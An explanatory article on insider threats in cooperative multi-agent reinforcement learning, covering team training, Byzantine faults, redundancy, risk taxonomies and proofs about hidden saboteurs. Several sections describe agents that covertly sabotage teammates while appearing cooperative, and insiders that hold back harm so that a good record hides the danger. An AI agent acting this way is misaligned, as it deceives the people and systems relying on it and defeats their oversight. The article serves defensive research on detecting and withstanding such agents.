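# Insider Threats in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Why They Matter Beyond Games

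## Teams of learned agents and the threat from within

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several agents, programs that each choose their own actions, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. In cooperative MARL, they all work for a shared score. Researchers have trained such teams, mostly in simulators, to set traffic signals, keep a power grid's voltage steady, fly drones in a swarm and handle objects with robot hands. Training usually assumes that every agent will keep doing what it learned to do. An insider breaks that assumption by acting against the team's goal while the others still treat it as a teammate. It may have broken down, an attacker may have taken it over, or it may be pursuing its own goal.

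### How a team learns

Reinforcement learning trains an agent through rewards. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, picks an action and gets a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that chooses an action based on what it has observed. The agent tries actions without being told which is correct, and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards those that led to a higher return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards counting slightly less. For example, a traffic signal at a single junction could observe the queues on its approaches, choose which approach gets a green light, and receive a reward that falls with every waiting car. After enough simulated rush hours, the policy will tend to serve long queues first, without switching so often that the time lost to amber phases cancels the gain.

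Now put five such signals in a row along a main road. Cars that the first signal lets through soon reach the second, so a signal that trains only on its own queue can clear it by flooding the next junction. Cooperative MARL removes that incentive by giving all five the same team reward, for instance minus the number of cars waiting anywhere on the road. The usual formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, build it from eight parts:

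| Symbol | Meaning | For the five signals |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{N}$ | The set of agents | The signals, numbered 1 to 5 |
| $\mathcal{S}$ | The possible states of the whole environment | The position of every car and the colour of every light |
| $\mathcal{O}$ | The observations that members can receive | Queue lengths at each signal's own junction |
| $O$ | The function from the state to each member's observation | The road detectors |
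| $\mathcal{A}$ | The joint actions, one choice per member | Five choices of which direction gets green |
| $\mathcal{P}$ | The probability of each next state, given the state and the joint action | How traffic moves on under those lights |
| $R$ | The shared reward | Minus the number of cars waiting on the whole road |
| $\gamma$ | The discount factor, at least 0 and below 1 | How much a jam later counts against a jam now |

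Each signal $i$ keeps a history $\tau^i$ of what it has observed and done, and its policy $\pi^i(a^i \mid \tau^i)$ gives the probability of each action after that history. Training looks for the joint policy $\pi$, all five policies together, that maximises the expected return $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$, where $r_t$ is the team reward at step $t$. The team reward does not show which signals earned it, so if the whole road jams, a signal cannot use the reward to determine whether its own timing or a neighbour's caused the jam. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) lists this problem, called credit assignment, among the particular difficulties of cooperative teams.

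Most teams of learned agents train with more information than they have once deployed, an arrangement called centralised training with decentralised execution. Samvelyan and colleagues explain that in a simulator or laboratory, the learning algorithm can use the full state and every member's history, provided that each finished policy needs only its own member's history as input. For example, traffic signals can be trained in a simulator using the position of every car, even though each signal on the street will have only the readings from its own detectors.

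Many designers also use parameter sharing, in which several members run the same neural network on different inputs. All five junctions then supply training data for one network, which speeds up learning. But the members also share that network's weaknesses, and the 2025 study by Li and colleagues lists parameter sharing among the standard practices that can hurt a team when disturbances occur.

### What makes a member an insider

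Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, name all three origins of the problem: a member may malfunction, fall silently under someone else's control, or deliberately deviate from the joint plan. On the main road, a faulty controller could stick on green for a side street. An intruder would need access to a controller to take it over. One of the five signals could have a private goal if a neighbouring town runs it and has tuned it to keep the town's own streets clear.

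Some researchers use the word only for the last case. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Learning-Based Mitigation of Insider Threats*, define an insider as a team member who covertly departs from the team's best strategy for a private objective while appearing to cooperate. Their examples come from control engineering. In one, a driver brakes as if to let another car merge, then accelerates into it to shift the blame and claim on the insurance. In another, a person helping a robot carry a couch secretly stops doing their share. In their model, the insider minimises a cost with three parts: the distance from the state it would privately prefer, its own effort, and a penalty $\rho\,\lVert u_2 - u_2^*\rVert^2$ on the gap between its action $u_2$ and the action $u_2^*$ that a loyal member would take. A larger $\rho$ makes the insider more cautious, so it stays closer to normal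 behaviour.

The practical argument for the broader definition, which includes faults, is that the honest members (those still following their trained policies) often cannot tell a fault from a takeover, and a defence that withstands the worst behaviour also withstands an accident. The likely damage from the two still differs a good deal. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, associate hardware and software errors with random actions and takeovers with adversarial ones. A random fault may never produce the most harmful action, but an attacker can search for it. As long as the honest members' policies stay fixed, they are part of the insider's environment, so finding the most harmful behaviour is an ordinary single-agent reinforcement-learning problem. The result is an adversarial policy, which lowers the others'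 reward through actions that the rules allow.

### Where and when the harm enters

An attacker can corrupt what a team member perceives, does, or tells the others. In an observation attack, for example, someone feeds the third signal false detector readings that show an empty main road, and its intact policy will give green to the side street. In an action attack, the readings are correct, but the controller does something other than what the trained policy chose. In teams that exchange messages, a signal could also announce a wave of cars that does not exist.

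The distinction matters because protection against one kind of attack may not carry over to another. In the same 2025 study, Li and colleagues disturbed observations and actions separately, either lightly across all members or more heavily in one. Policies that withstood noise in everyone's actions could still fail when one member's observations were noisy. Sun and Wang stress that messages also differ from actions because a receiver can screen a suspicious message but cannot undo an executed action. For example, an uncompromised traffic signal can ignore a neighbour's report that contradicts its own detectors, but it still has to handle the cars that the neighbour has already sent.

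Threat models also differ in when the attack begins, and most defences assume that it begins after training. In Li and colleagues' 2023 threat model, the team may use all available information during training, but during the attack each member follows a fixed policy, has only partial observations and does not know which ally has turned against the team. In Sun and Wang's model, the insiders act during training. An unknown, fixed group of members sees the team's planned joint action and may change its own part before execution. The learner observes the plan, the reward and the next state, but never the actions the members actually took. A city that trained its traffic signals on live traffic with one controller already hijacked would face this problem, because it would be learning from outcomes paired with the wrong actions.

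*Adaptive Mitigation of Insider Threats via Off-Policy Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies an insider that cooperates at first, then switches to selfish or hostile behaviour at a time unknown to the rest of the team. A trial period without incident is therefore weak evidence that a team has no such insider.

Two words describe how well a team copes. Robustness is how much performance it keeps while a disturbance lasts, and resilience is how well it recovers once the disturbance has ended. If a signal sticks for ten minutes, robustness concerns the traffic during those ten minutes and resilience concerns how quickly the queues dissolve after the repair. Li and colleagues, who complain that the MARL literature often mixes the two up, define them for a disturbance $u$ drawn from a set $\mathcal{U}$ as

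$$J^{\text{robust}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,u}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad J^{\text{resilience}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_u}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=t_u}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

In the first expression, the team starts from a normal state $s_0$ and $u$ acts throughout. In the second, the team starts at time $t_u$ from a state $s_u$ left by the disturbance, then acts undisturbed. A policy can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Some policies recover from almost any starting state but fail under constant noise, while others run steadily under noise but have never learned to get out of an unusual state. Both measures average over disturbances. Sun and Wang use a stricter measure, the security value, which is the return a policy guarantees against the worst behaviour available to the insider.

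### The same phrase in organisational security

Security departments used the phrase "insider threat" for people long before it was applied to learned agents. *Defining Insider Threats*, a reference page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as any person who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. The threat is that this person will use that access or knowledge to do harm, knowingly or unknowingly. The page covers carelessness and accidents as well as malice, so the MARL usage, which includes faults, is fairly close to CISA's.

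The takeover of an agent also has a parallel in companies. Rex Booth, chief information security officer at the identity-security vendor SailPoint, told Security Magazine in September 2026 that insider incidents typically involve malicious individuals, honest mistakes or outsiders who have compromised legitimate accounts. He also counted AI agents inside a company as possible insiders. According to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*, this goes further than CISA's updated guide explicitly does.

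Insider threats in human organisations and in MARL teams differ more in the harm they do than in their origins. Much of CISA's list concerns secrets and property, such as espionage, unauthorised disclosure and theft, but an agent controlling a traffic signal has little secret information to leak. An insider in a MARL team does damage through the actions the team needs it to take, and that damage is measured by the return the team loses.

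### From traitorous generals to lost control

The technical study of treacherous components began in distributed computing. In 1980, *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, by Pease, Shostak and Lamport, showed that a system of three processors cannot tolerate a fault in one of them if the faulty processor sends different information to different parts of the system. Engineers had generally assumed that three were enough. Two years later, the same researchers gave the problem its lasting name in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, which describes generals around an enemy city who must agree by messenger on whether to attack, although some of them may be traitors.

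The difficulty arises even with a commander and two lieutenants when one of the three is a traitor. Lieutenant 1 receives the order to attack, then hears from Lieutenant 2 that the commander ordered a retreat. Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders. Because the commander may be loyal, Lieutenant 1 must obey and attack. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who was ordered to retreat must retreat, so a treacherous commander can make one attack while the other retreats. Lamport and colleagues show that ordinary messages allow agreement only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal, which means at least $3m+1$ generals for $m$ traitors. Signed messages that cannot be forged remove that limit.

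MARL researchers borrowed the word "Byzantine" for a team member that keeps running but may behave arbitrarily. The two-thirds rule does not carry over, because it concerns agreement on a message. Loyal generals can reach agreement by comparing the messages they received and taking the majority, but four honest signals cannot use a majority vote to control which colour the fifth shows.

Work on learned teams that may lose a member took shape around 2018, with power supply as its motive. Smart grids need communication channels to manage energy across many sites, and attackers can target those channels. In that year Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues, in *Learning robust policies when losing control*, considered separate controllers, any of which a hacker, an earthquake or a mechanical defect might knock off its policy. Their method adds one number to a standard algorithm, Q-learning, which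 estimates the return $Q(s,a_1,a_2)$ from taking actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ in state $s$. The number $\kappa$ is the assumed probability of an attack on one of two agents. When the algorithm judges how good the next state is, it uses

$$V(s) = (1-\kappa)\,Q(s,a_1^*,a_2^*) + \frac{\kappa}{2}\min_{a_1} Q(s,a_1,a_2^*) + \frac{\kappa}{2}\min_{a_2} Q(s,a_1^*,a_2),$$

where $a_1^*$ and $a_2^*$ are the best joint choice. The first term is the value with both agents in control. Each of the others supposes that one agent does the worst thing it can while its partner carries on as planned. With $\kappa = 0$ the method is plain Q-learning.

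The test was a grid with puddles, in which one agent controlled movement to the right and the other movement downwards. The agents lost 1 point for each move and 1,000 for entering a puddle. Plain Q-learning found the shortest path, 10 steps along the edges of the puddles, where one wrong move could land the agents in one. The modified Q-learning stayed farther from the puddles, and its path grew to 13 steps at $\kappa = 0.01$ and 16 at $\kappa = 0.3$. In a follow-up, *Towards learning to best respond when losing control*, Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2018) had two agents steer one simulated robot, trained them for 200,000 episodes without attacks and then tested them over 50,000 episodes with attacks. The modified Q-learning again beat the plain version. A team can therefore prepare for an insider it has never encountered, at least if the designer knows roughly how often to expect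 one. With $\kappa$ fixed at 0.01, the advantage over all the standard algorithms lasted up to a true attack probability of 0.05 in the version where the agents could communicate fully. None of the experiments involved a power grid, and they allowed only one compromised agent at a time.

### Why so much of the evidence comes from a video game

Samvelyan and colleagues released the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a richer test bed for cooperative MARL, in 2019 because most papers in the field used one-off toy problems, which made progress hard to measure. SMAC consists of short battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, ranging from two units against one to 27 marines against 30. A separate agent controls each allied unit, while the game's built-in script controls the enemy. Each agent sees only what lies within a fixed radius of its unit, and cannot distinguish a teammate outside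 that radius from a dead one. It can move its unit, stop it or attack an enemy in range until the unit dies.

The team reward counts damage to the enemy, with a bonus for each kill and a larger one for victory. *Grounded Answers for Multi-agent Decision-making Problem through Generative World Model* (2024) describes settings in which all allied units share parameters and the bonuses, before scaling, are 10 points for a kill and 200 for victory. The main measure of performance is the share of battles won.

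SMAC suits the study of insiders because a researcher can easily repeat the same battle thousands of times, put a hostile policy in control of one marine and count the extra defeats without harming anyone. The same trial on a working road network would cause real jams and possibly crashes. Researchers began attacking learned StarCraft teams soon after the benchmark appeared, and SMAC is still used for cooperative MARL generally, for example in *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2025).

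## The argument that teams fail differently from single agents

Early AI safety research mostly considered one agent at a time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) set out five research problems about accidents and illustrated them with a fictional office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase to finish sooner, or switch off its camera so that it sees no mess. It might throw away a phone because nobody can check every item, or push a wet mop into a socket while trying things out. It might also carry habits from the office to a factory floor where they are dangerous. The robot works alone and never depends on another agent to do its job, though other agents appear in a short passage on side effects as parties whose interests it should not harm.

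*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of AI safety research still concerned a single system, often with a single human in mind. That focus matters if individually safe agents can form an unsafe system, as *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) argues they can. The paper calls security in multi-agent systems "non-compositional" for this reason.

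The argument that a cooperative team with an insider fails differently from a single agent rests on five claims. A larger team is more likely to contain an insider. Team members learn to rely on partners who never fail. The shared reward does not show who caused a loss. A harmful action, unlike a false message, cannot be filtered out afterwards. Members that share one neural network also share its flaws. Some of these claims are much stronger than others, and some distinguish teams from ordinary computer networks better than from single agents.

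### More members, more ways in

Suppose that each member of a team becomes an insider with probability $q$, independently of the others. All $n$ members stay honest with probability $(1-q)^n$, so the chance of at least one insider is

$$P(\text{at least one insider}) = 1-(1-q)^n.$$

If each member independently has a probability $q = 1\%$ of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 4.9% for five traffic signals and 39.5% for a swarm of 50 drones. This calculation treats all members alike, but an attacker can pick the least protected one. In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) think it realistic that an attacker could gain access to one node of a distributed system but be unable to affect all of them.

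The formula doesn't account for how much harm each insider does. The expected share of insiders is $q$ for a team of any size. Suppose $q = 1\%$ and the team has 50 drones. If each insider reduces the team's return by one-fiftieth, the expected loss is 1%, the same as for a single agent with a 1% chance of failing completely. If one insider is enough to ruin the whole job, the expected loss is 39.5%. A larger team is therefore more dangerous only when one member can do more damage than its share of the work, which depends largely on how the others have learned to work with it.

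### Partners who never fail in training

In a simple example, three robots can either lift a heavy load together or carry small loads alone. Lifting together earns the team 10, but if one robot does not lift, the load drops and the team loses 5. Each robot working alone earns 2. An insider contributes nothing in either case.

| Team's choice | No insider | One insider |
|---|---|---|
| Lift together | 10 | −5 |
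| Work alone | 6 | 4 |

Let $p$ be the chance that one of the three is an insider. Lifting together earns $10(1-p) - 5p = 10 - 15p$ on average, and working alone earns $6(1-p) + 4p = 6 - 2p$. Lifting together is therefore better only when $10 - 15p > 6 - 2p$, which means $p < 4/13$, or about 31%.

If all three robots work properly throughout training, $p$ is zero and the team learns to lift, because 10 is more than 6. It never encounters the right-hand column, so it can't learn which jobs go slightly worse without one partner and which collapse. Klima and colleagues' modified Q-learning addressed this gap by putting an assumed attack probability back into the calculation.

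The threshold also falls as the team grows. If each robot turns independently with probability $q$, the three should lift while $q$ is below about 11.8%. Suppose the team and its payoffs are ten times larger, so that 30 robots earn 100 for a successful lift, lose 50 for a drop and earn 60 between them by working alone. If all 30 must lift, the threshold drops to about 1%. A large team may therefore do better working separately even when a small team of the same robots should cooperate.

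Reliance does much less harm if the team can change strategy. Suppose the robots have ten rounds, try lifting together in the first, and switch to working alone if the load drops. Without an insider they earn 100. With one they lose 5, then earn 4 in each of the nine remaining rounds, for a total of 31. Always working alone would earn 60 without an insider and 40 with one. Trying the lift first is therefore better as long as $p$ is below 40/49, or about 82%. This assumes that one dropped load reveals the problem and that the insider cannot lift honestly in the first round and sabotage a later one. It also assumes that the team has learned to switch, which it has no reason to learn if no lifts fail during training.

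Lin and colleagues hypothesise that the cooperation which lets a team outperform separate agents also makes it more vulnerable when one member fails. They also point out that several training algorithms learn to estimate the team's total reward on the assumption that every agent will choose its best action, so the estimate becomes inaccurate when one does not. Testing the hypothesis properly would require comparing teams that cooperate closely with teams that cooperate loosely, not just showing that one bad member can hurt a closely cooperating team.

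A single agent can also depend on something that never failed in training, such as wheels that always gripped. Amodei and colleagues would call this distributional shift, a difference between the training environment and the real one. Relying on teammates creates the same problem, but it is harder to avoid because better coordination often means depending more on teammates that might fail.

### Who dropped the load

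When the load drops, all three robots receive the same reward of −5. An honest robot knows that it lifted, but it can't tell from the reward which partner to suspect. Hammond and colleagues list this credit-assignment problem as one cause of poor coordination, even in fully honest teams. An insider makes the problem harder. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that the classical methods for dividing credit assume shared goals and honest participation, so a method that works well during training may be useless for finding a saboteur.

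A single agent faces part of this problem too. It has to work out which of its earlier actions led to a bad result, but not which agent took them.

This difficulty comes from relying on the reward, but designers can collect other evidence. A force sensor in each gripper would show at once which robot let go. Designers can also change the groups. If there is only one insider, and two trios with only one robot in common both fail to lift, the shared robot is the insider. *Improved Swarm Engineering* (2020) describes a method, inspired by the immune system, in which robots vote on which of their peers is faulty. The method identified a faulty robot with high accuracy in real swarms, even when the behaviour of the whole swarm changed over time. Voting needs enough honest voters and a fault that shows in behaviour, so an insider that deviates only slightly or rarely would be harder to catch.

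Some defences work without identifying the culprit. The three robots can go back to working alone without knowing who dropped the load, and Sun and Wang's learning algorithm plans for the worst case without identifying the compromised members. Identification matters more for repair. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note that outside attackers and badly designed rewards may cause damage that looks the same, although the remedy is tighter access control in the first case and a new reward in the second.

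### Actions that no filter can undo

Sun and Wang's contrast between messages and actions explains why defences designed for computer networks do not carry over directly. It does less to distinguish teams from single agents, because a single cleaning robot that puts a wet mop in a socket cannot undo that action either.

In a team, the honest members have to keep acting in a situation the insider has created. If three robots are carrying a load and one lets go, the other two are left holding it as it tilts. If they have never handled a tilting load, their next movements may make things worse, even though both are following their trained policies. The damage then comes partly from the insider's action and partly from the honest members' response.

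Messages can cause the same trouble once a teammate acts on them. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe a compromised robot that feeds false sensor readings into a map shared by its fleet, and an attacker who makes robots in a tight formation detect obstacles that are not there. A teammate could discard the false reading before moving, but doing so no longer helps once it has swerved into its neighbour.

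They also treat reversibility as a matter of degree. An operator can roll back a transaction or restore a system from a backup. Revoking a leaked password prevents further misuse but does not make the password secret again. They use these differences to decide where a system needs a hard stop or a person's approval, and which actions no agent should take on its own. Hammond and colleagues suggest building ways to undo agents' actions into the infrastructure that agents use. That works better for software than for lifting, where a useful safeguard has to act before the load falls, for example by locking the gripper closed while the load is in the air.

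### One flaw in every member

Parameter sharing undermines the exposure calculation's assumption that members fail independently. Suppose 50 drones run the same network, which has a 1% chance of failing in the conditions they are about to meet. The chance of any failure is then 1%, far below the 39.5% for independent drones, but if one drone fails, all 50 do. The expected number of failed drones is 0.5 in both cases.

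The exposure claim and the shared-flaw claim therefore cannot both apply in full to the same cause of failure, and adding up both risks for the same bug counts it twice. A worn motor or a stolen controller will usually affect one member, while a software bug or a corrupted update is more likely to affect them all.

A flaw shared by every drone in a team removes the protection that the team's numbers would otherwise have given it, though it does not by itself make the team more likely to fail than a single drone with the same network. Sharing a policy also makes an insider's work easier, because an attacker who captures one drone has a copy of the policy its teammates follow and can work out how they will respond to a given observation.

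Hammond and colleagues discuss the same problem on a larger scale. Many AI agents are built on a few foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses. Agents built on the same model may share security holes and biases even if different companies operate them. Training team members separately would reduce the overlap, but the team would lose the pooled experience that makes parameter sharing attractive.

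### When numbers make a team safer

People often build teams of machines because a single machine can break. Hammond and colleagues give this as one reason for deploying several agents on the same task, since others may succeed where one fails. Similarly, according to the survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), Winfield and Nembrini attributed the robustness of robot swarms to high redundancy, the lack of central control, and the use of simple robots working in parallel.

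The exposure calculation itself can support this objection. A team of 50 with $q = 1\%$ has a 39.5% chance of containing an insider, but it may be able to cope with one. The chance that it contains more insiders than it can absorb falls quickly:

| Insiders the team can absorb | Chance that it has more than that |
|---|---|
| 0 | 39.5% |
| 1 | 8.9% |
| 2 | 1.4% |
| 3 | 0.16% |

A single agent fails 1% of the time under the same assumption. The team is therefore safer than a single agent if it can tolerate any three insiders, but riskier if it can tolerate at most two.

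Some simulated swarms tolerate far more than that. In *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024), a simulated swarm of 65 robots eventually reached its destination even though two-thirds of them had failed, including the robot that coordinated the rest. *Split over n resource sharing problem* (2026) simulated agents covering an area, either alone or in groups of different sizes. Agents in larger groups were more likely to fail at each step, to represent the fragility of smaller robots, while a lone agent never failed. Groups of 1,000 still consistently outperformed a single agent when the failure rate stayed below 0.7% per step, but small groups eventually fell behind.

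But the failed robots in both simulations stopped working. A faulty robot that keeps running can be worse than a missing one, and *Improved Swarm Engineering* cites a finding by Bjerknes and colleagues that larger swarms can be less robust than smaller ones. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) illustrates how this happens with simulated swarms of 5, 10 and 20 robots, in which up to 60% of the robots had sensor and motor faults. Robots that got stuck in corridors blocked the others, although those that failed outside the corridors reduced traffic and let the rest move faster. The swarms tolerated individual failures unless too few working robots remained or other robots depended on a failed one.

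*Swarm Performance Indicators* (2023) offers a way to separate the harm a faulty robot does from the loss of its work. The method compares a swarm of 25 robots, one of them faulty, with a swarm of 24 healthy robots. If the swarm of 24 does better, the faulty robot is hindering the others. In a worked example with up to three faulty robots, the swarm tolerated three that could not communicate, but only two that always reported being in the delivery area.

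Redundancy therefore makes a team safer than one agent when other members can take over the lost work, enough of them remain, their failures are mostly independent, and the failed member does not get in the way. The lifting robots do not meet the first condition because two of them cannot lift the load. If a member is hijacked, the last condition fails because the attacker can keep it active and search for the most damaging actions it could take. The faulty robots in these swarm studies were not trying to cause the most damage.

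### Is this ordinary fault tolerance or computer security?

Much of what protects a learned team comes from long-established work on fault tolerance and security. Strong authentication and limited access rights reduce $q$ whether the controller is a neural network or a timer, and reducing $q$ is the most direct way to reduce exposure.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues regard Byzantine fault tolerance as a foundation for the field, but reply that its threat models do not cover autonomous agents, especially those that communicate in ordinary language. They add that classical security research on networked control usually assumes fixed controllers and fairly simple, linear dynamics. They write about agents built on foundation models, so their point about language barely applies to five traffic signals that exchange queue lengths in a fixed format.

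Tulane University's *Learning to Secure Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning Systems*, the description of a project funded by the US National Science Foundation, makes a broader claim that does cover such teams. It says that decentralisation and the way agents explore create vulnerabilities not seen in standalone machine learning or traditional distributed systems. It states this as a premise and does not demonstrate it.

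The lifting example gives a more convincing reply. A standard way to cope with an unreliable computer is to run the same calculation on three machines and accept the majority answer. This works because working machines give the same answer, and a wrong answer does no harm until someone uses it. But when three robots each hold a different corner of a load, outvoting the one that lets go will not keep the load up. Authentication does not help either, because the insider is the real third robot. Classical methods can make that robot less likely to fail or limit the force it can apply, but changing how the other two have learned to rely on it takes different training or a different task.

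### One agent with many limbs

If a central program controls every movement, the team resembles a single agent with many limbs, and the insider resembles a limb that has stopped obeying. Sun and Wang's model, in which a central policy plans the joint action, closely fits this description. The insider remains a threat in their model because the planner never observes what each member actually did.

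The objection is largely right mathematically. Sun and Wang reduce the problem to a single decision-maker in an environment that may respond in the worst possible way, and a lone robot with an unreliable arm could be modeled the same way. A centrally controlled team therefore does not need an entirely separate theory.

Still, Sun and Wang's insider can read the plan and choose the most damaging response to it, which a worn-out arm cannot do. They show that the kind of policy the team needs depends on whether the insider sees the plan before acting. The comparison also fits most MARL teams badly once they are deployed, because under decentralised execution no central controller notices the tilting load and redirects the other two robots. A designer could add one, but Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note that a central planner is itself a single point of failure.

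### Where the risk taxonomies put an insider

Hammond and colleagues include only risks that are new, much harder or different in kind when there are several agents. They sort failures by the agents' goals:

- **Miscoordination** occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together.
- **Conflict** occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate.
- **Collusion** occurs when agents cooperate although people want them to compete, as in a market.

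Seven risk factors can lead to these failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (a group acquiring goals or abilities that no member has), and multi-agent security.

Hammond and colleagues give an example of miscoordination without an insider. They trained one language model on American driving conventions, which require drivers to move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, which they describe as requiring a move to the left. Although each model followed its own rules correctly, together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The researchers expect such problems to shrink as AI systems get better at communicating, but that is less reassuring when there is an insider, which can use better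 communication to mislead.

An insider does not fit neatly into any one of the three groups. If one of the lifting robots has a private goal, the failure looks like conflict. If its motor has burned out, the failure has nothing to do with goals, and Hammond and colleagues discuss failures caused by incompetence or vulnerability under their risk factors instead. The two honest robots cannot tell which has happened, so the classification is more useful to an investigator afterwards than to the team at the time.

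Schroeder de Witt and colleagues sort by type of threat instead. Their ten classes are privacy and information integrity, collusion and exfiltration, exploitation, swarm attacks, heterogeneous attacks (which combine agents with different abilities), attacks on oversight, cascades, conflict and social dilemmas, physical attacks, and sociotechnical threats such as mass manipulation. Separately, they describe how attacks vary along eight dimensions, including how easily a defender can detect an attack, trace it and reverse it. The five claims about teams end up scattered across both schemes:

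| Claim | Hammond and colleagues | Schroeder de Witt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A larger team is more exposed | Multi-agent security, through vulnerable agents | No class of its own, but each agent adds a point of attack |
| Members rely on each other | Closest to cascading security failures | Physical attacks that exploit the need to coordinate, and cascades |
| The reward does not show who is to blame | Miscoordination, through credit assignment | Attributability |
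| Actions cannot be filtered out afterwards | No class of its own, but they propose tools for undoing actions | Reversibility |
| Members share one flaw | Network effects, through correlated failures | No class of its own |

Neither taxonomy is evidence of how often such failures happen. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues say they are trying to anticipate threats that multi-agent systems make possible but that have not yet been widely observed. Hammond and colleagues use real events and experiments where they can, but many of these involve markets or language models, and few involve a trained team with a bad member.

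*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) puts multi-agent risks in a separate class, citing Hammond and colleagues, and argues that evaluations of single agents cannot predict them. This class includes cascading failures, in which one agent's error spreads to others and does more harm than that agent could have done alone.

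## Mathematical results on teams with a hidden insider

A proof covers every case that fits its assumptions, including attacks nobody has thought to try, but it is only as relevant to a real road network or drone swarm as those assumptions are realistic. Existing proofs about hidden insiders give guarantees for centrally planned teams in which the insider may do anything, for pairs of vehicles in which one has a private goal, and for networks of agents that learn by sharing estimates.

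### What a team can guarantee

In Sun and Wang's model, the team works through $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, such as $K$ rush hours with $H$ signal changes in each. At every step, a central policy selects a joint action $a$ for the state $s$, and the insiders secretly replace their part of it with any choice $u$. The team sees only the planned action $a$, a reward between 0 and 1, and the next state.

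The security value of a policy $\pi$, its guaranteed return against the worst sabotage, is

$$W(\pi) = \min_{q}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi,q}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} R_h\Big].$$

Here $q$ ranges over every way of replacing the insiders' part of the plan, including those that are random or depend on everything that has happened so far. The best guarantee any policy can give is $v^* = \max_\pi W(\pi)$.

A team that knew the environment and the identity of the insiders could compute $v^*$ backwards from the last step. Let $V_h(s)$ be the best guarantee from state $s$ at step $h$ onwards, with nothing left to earn after step $H$. Then

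$$V_h(s) = \max_a\, \min_u\ \mathbb{E}\big[R + V_{h+1}(S')\big],$$

where $S'$ is the next state. For each plan, the team finds the replacement that does the most harm, counting both the immediate reward and everything that follows. It then chooses the plan whose worst case is least bad. Sun and Wang prove that this calculation gives the exact answer even if the insiders randomise and remember the whole history. The team needs no memory or randomness of its own, because one fixed plan for each step and state is enough.

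Their proof relies on the insiders being able to sabotage the team at every step. An insider that could risk only three acts of sabotage without being noticed would have to save them for the best moments. Its choices at different steps would then depend on one another, and the calculation would overestimate the damage.

### Why a good record may certify nothing

A team that does not know its environment has to learn, and security regret measures how far its policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$ fall short of the best guarantee along the way:

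$$\text{Security regret} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(v^* - W(\pi_k)\big).$$

This depends on what the insiders could have done, whereas the team's records depend on what they did. Let $m_k$ be the return that the team can expect in episode $k$ given the insiders' actual behaviour. Adding and subtracting $m_k$ splits each episode's shortfall in two:

$$v^* - W(\pi_k) = \underbrace{(v^* - m_k)}_{\text{return regret}} + \underbrace{(m_k - W(\pi_k))}_{\text{response gap}}.$$

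The return regret can be negative if the insiders go easy on the team, but the response gap cannot, because insiders can't do more harm than the worst possible sabotage. Suppose the best guarantee is 8 points per episode. A team's expected return is 9 because its insider has been mild, but its policy would earn only 3 against the worst sabotage. Its return regret is −1, its response gap is 6 and its security regret is 5. Someone who looked only at the returns would think the team was doing better than the safest possible policy.

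Sun and Wang prove that the response gap can hide all of the danger, using an example with two agents, one state and one step per episode. In traffic terms, one signal is honest and sends cars along a northern or a southern route. The other signal is the insider, and the team may even know this. The insider can behave or sabotage. In world N, sabotage blocks only the southern route, and in world S it blocks only the northern one. The reward is 1 if the cars get through and 0 otherwise.

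| Route chosen | Insider behaves, either world | Insider sabotages, world N | Insider sabotages, world S |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| South | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the insider cooperates in every episode, the team earns 1 each time whichever route it picks, so its records are identical in the two worlds. Each world has a safe route, so the best guaranteed return is also 1 and the return regret is zero.

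Now let $p$ be the probability that the team's policy chooses north in a given episode. The policy guarantees $p$ in world N and $1-p$ in world S, so it falls short by $1-p$ in N and by $p$ in S. These shortfalls add up to 1. Over $K$ episodes, the expected security regrets in the two worlds therefore add up to $K$, and at least one of them must be $K/2$ or more. After 1,000 perfect rush hours, the expected security regret is at least 500 in one of the worlds. A better learning algorithm would not help, because the records are the same in both worlds.

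This result limits what a team can learn by watching, but it does not mean that every powerful insider makes security impossible. An insider that did as much harm as it could in every episode would reveal what the team needs to know, and the response gap would be zero. The problem arises when an insider does less harm than it could.

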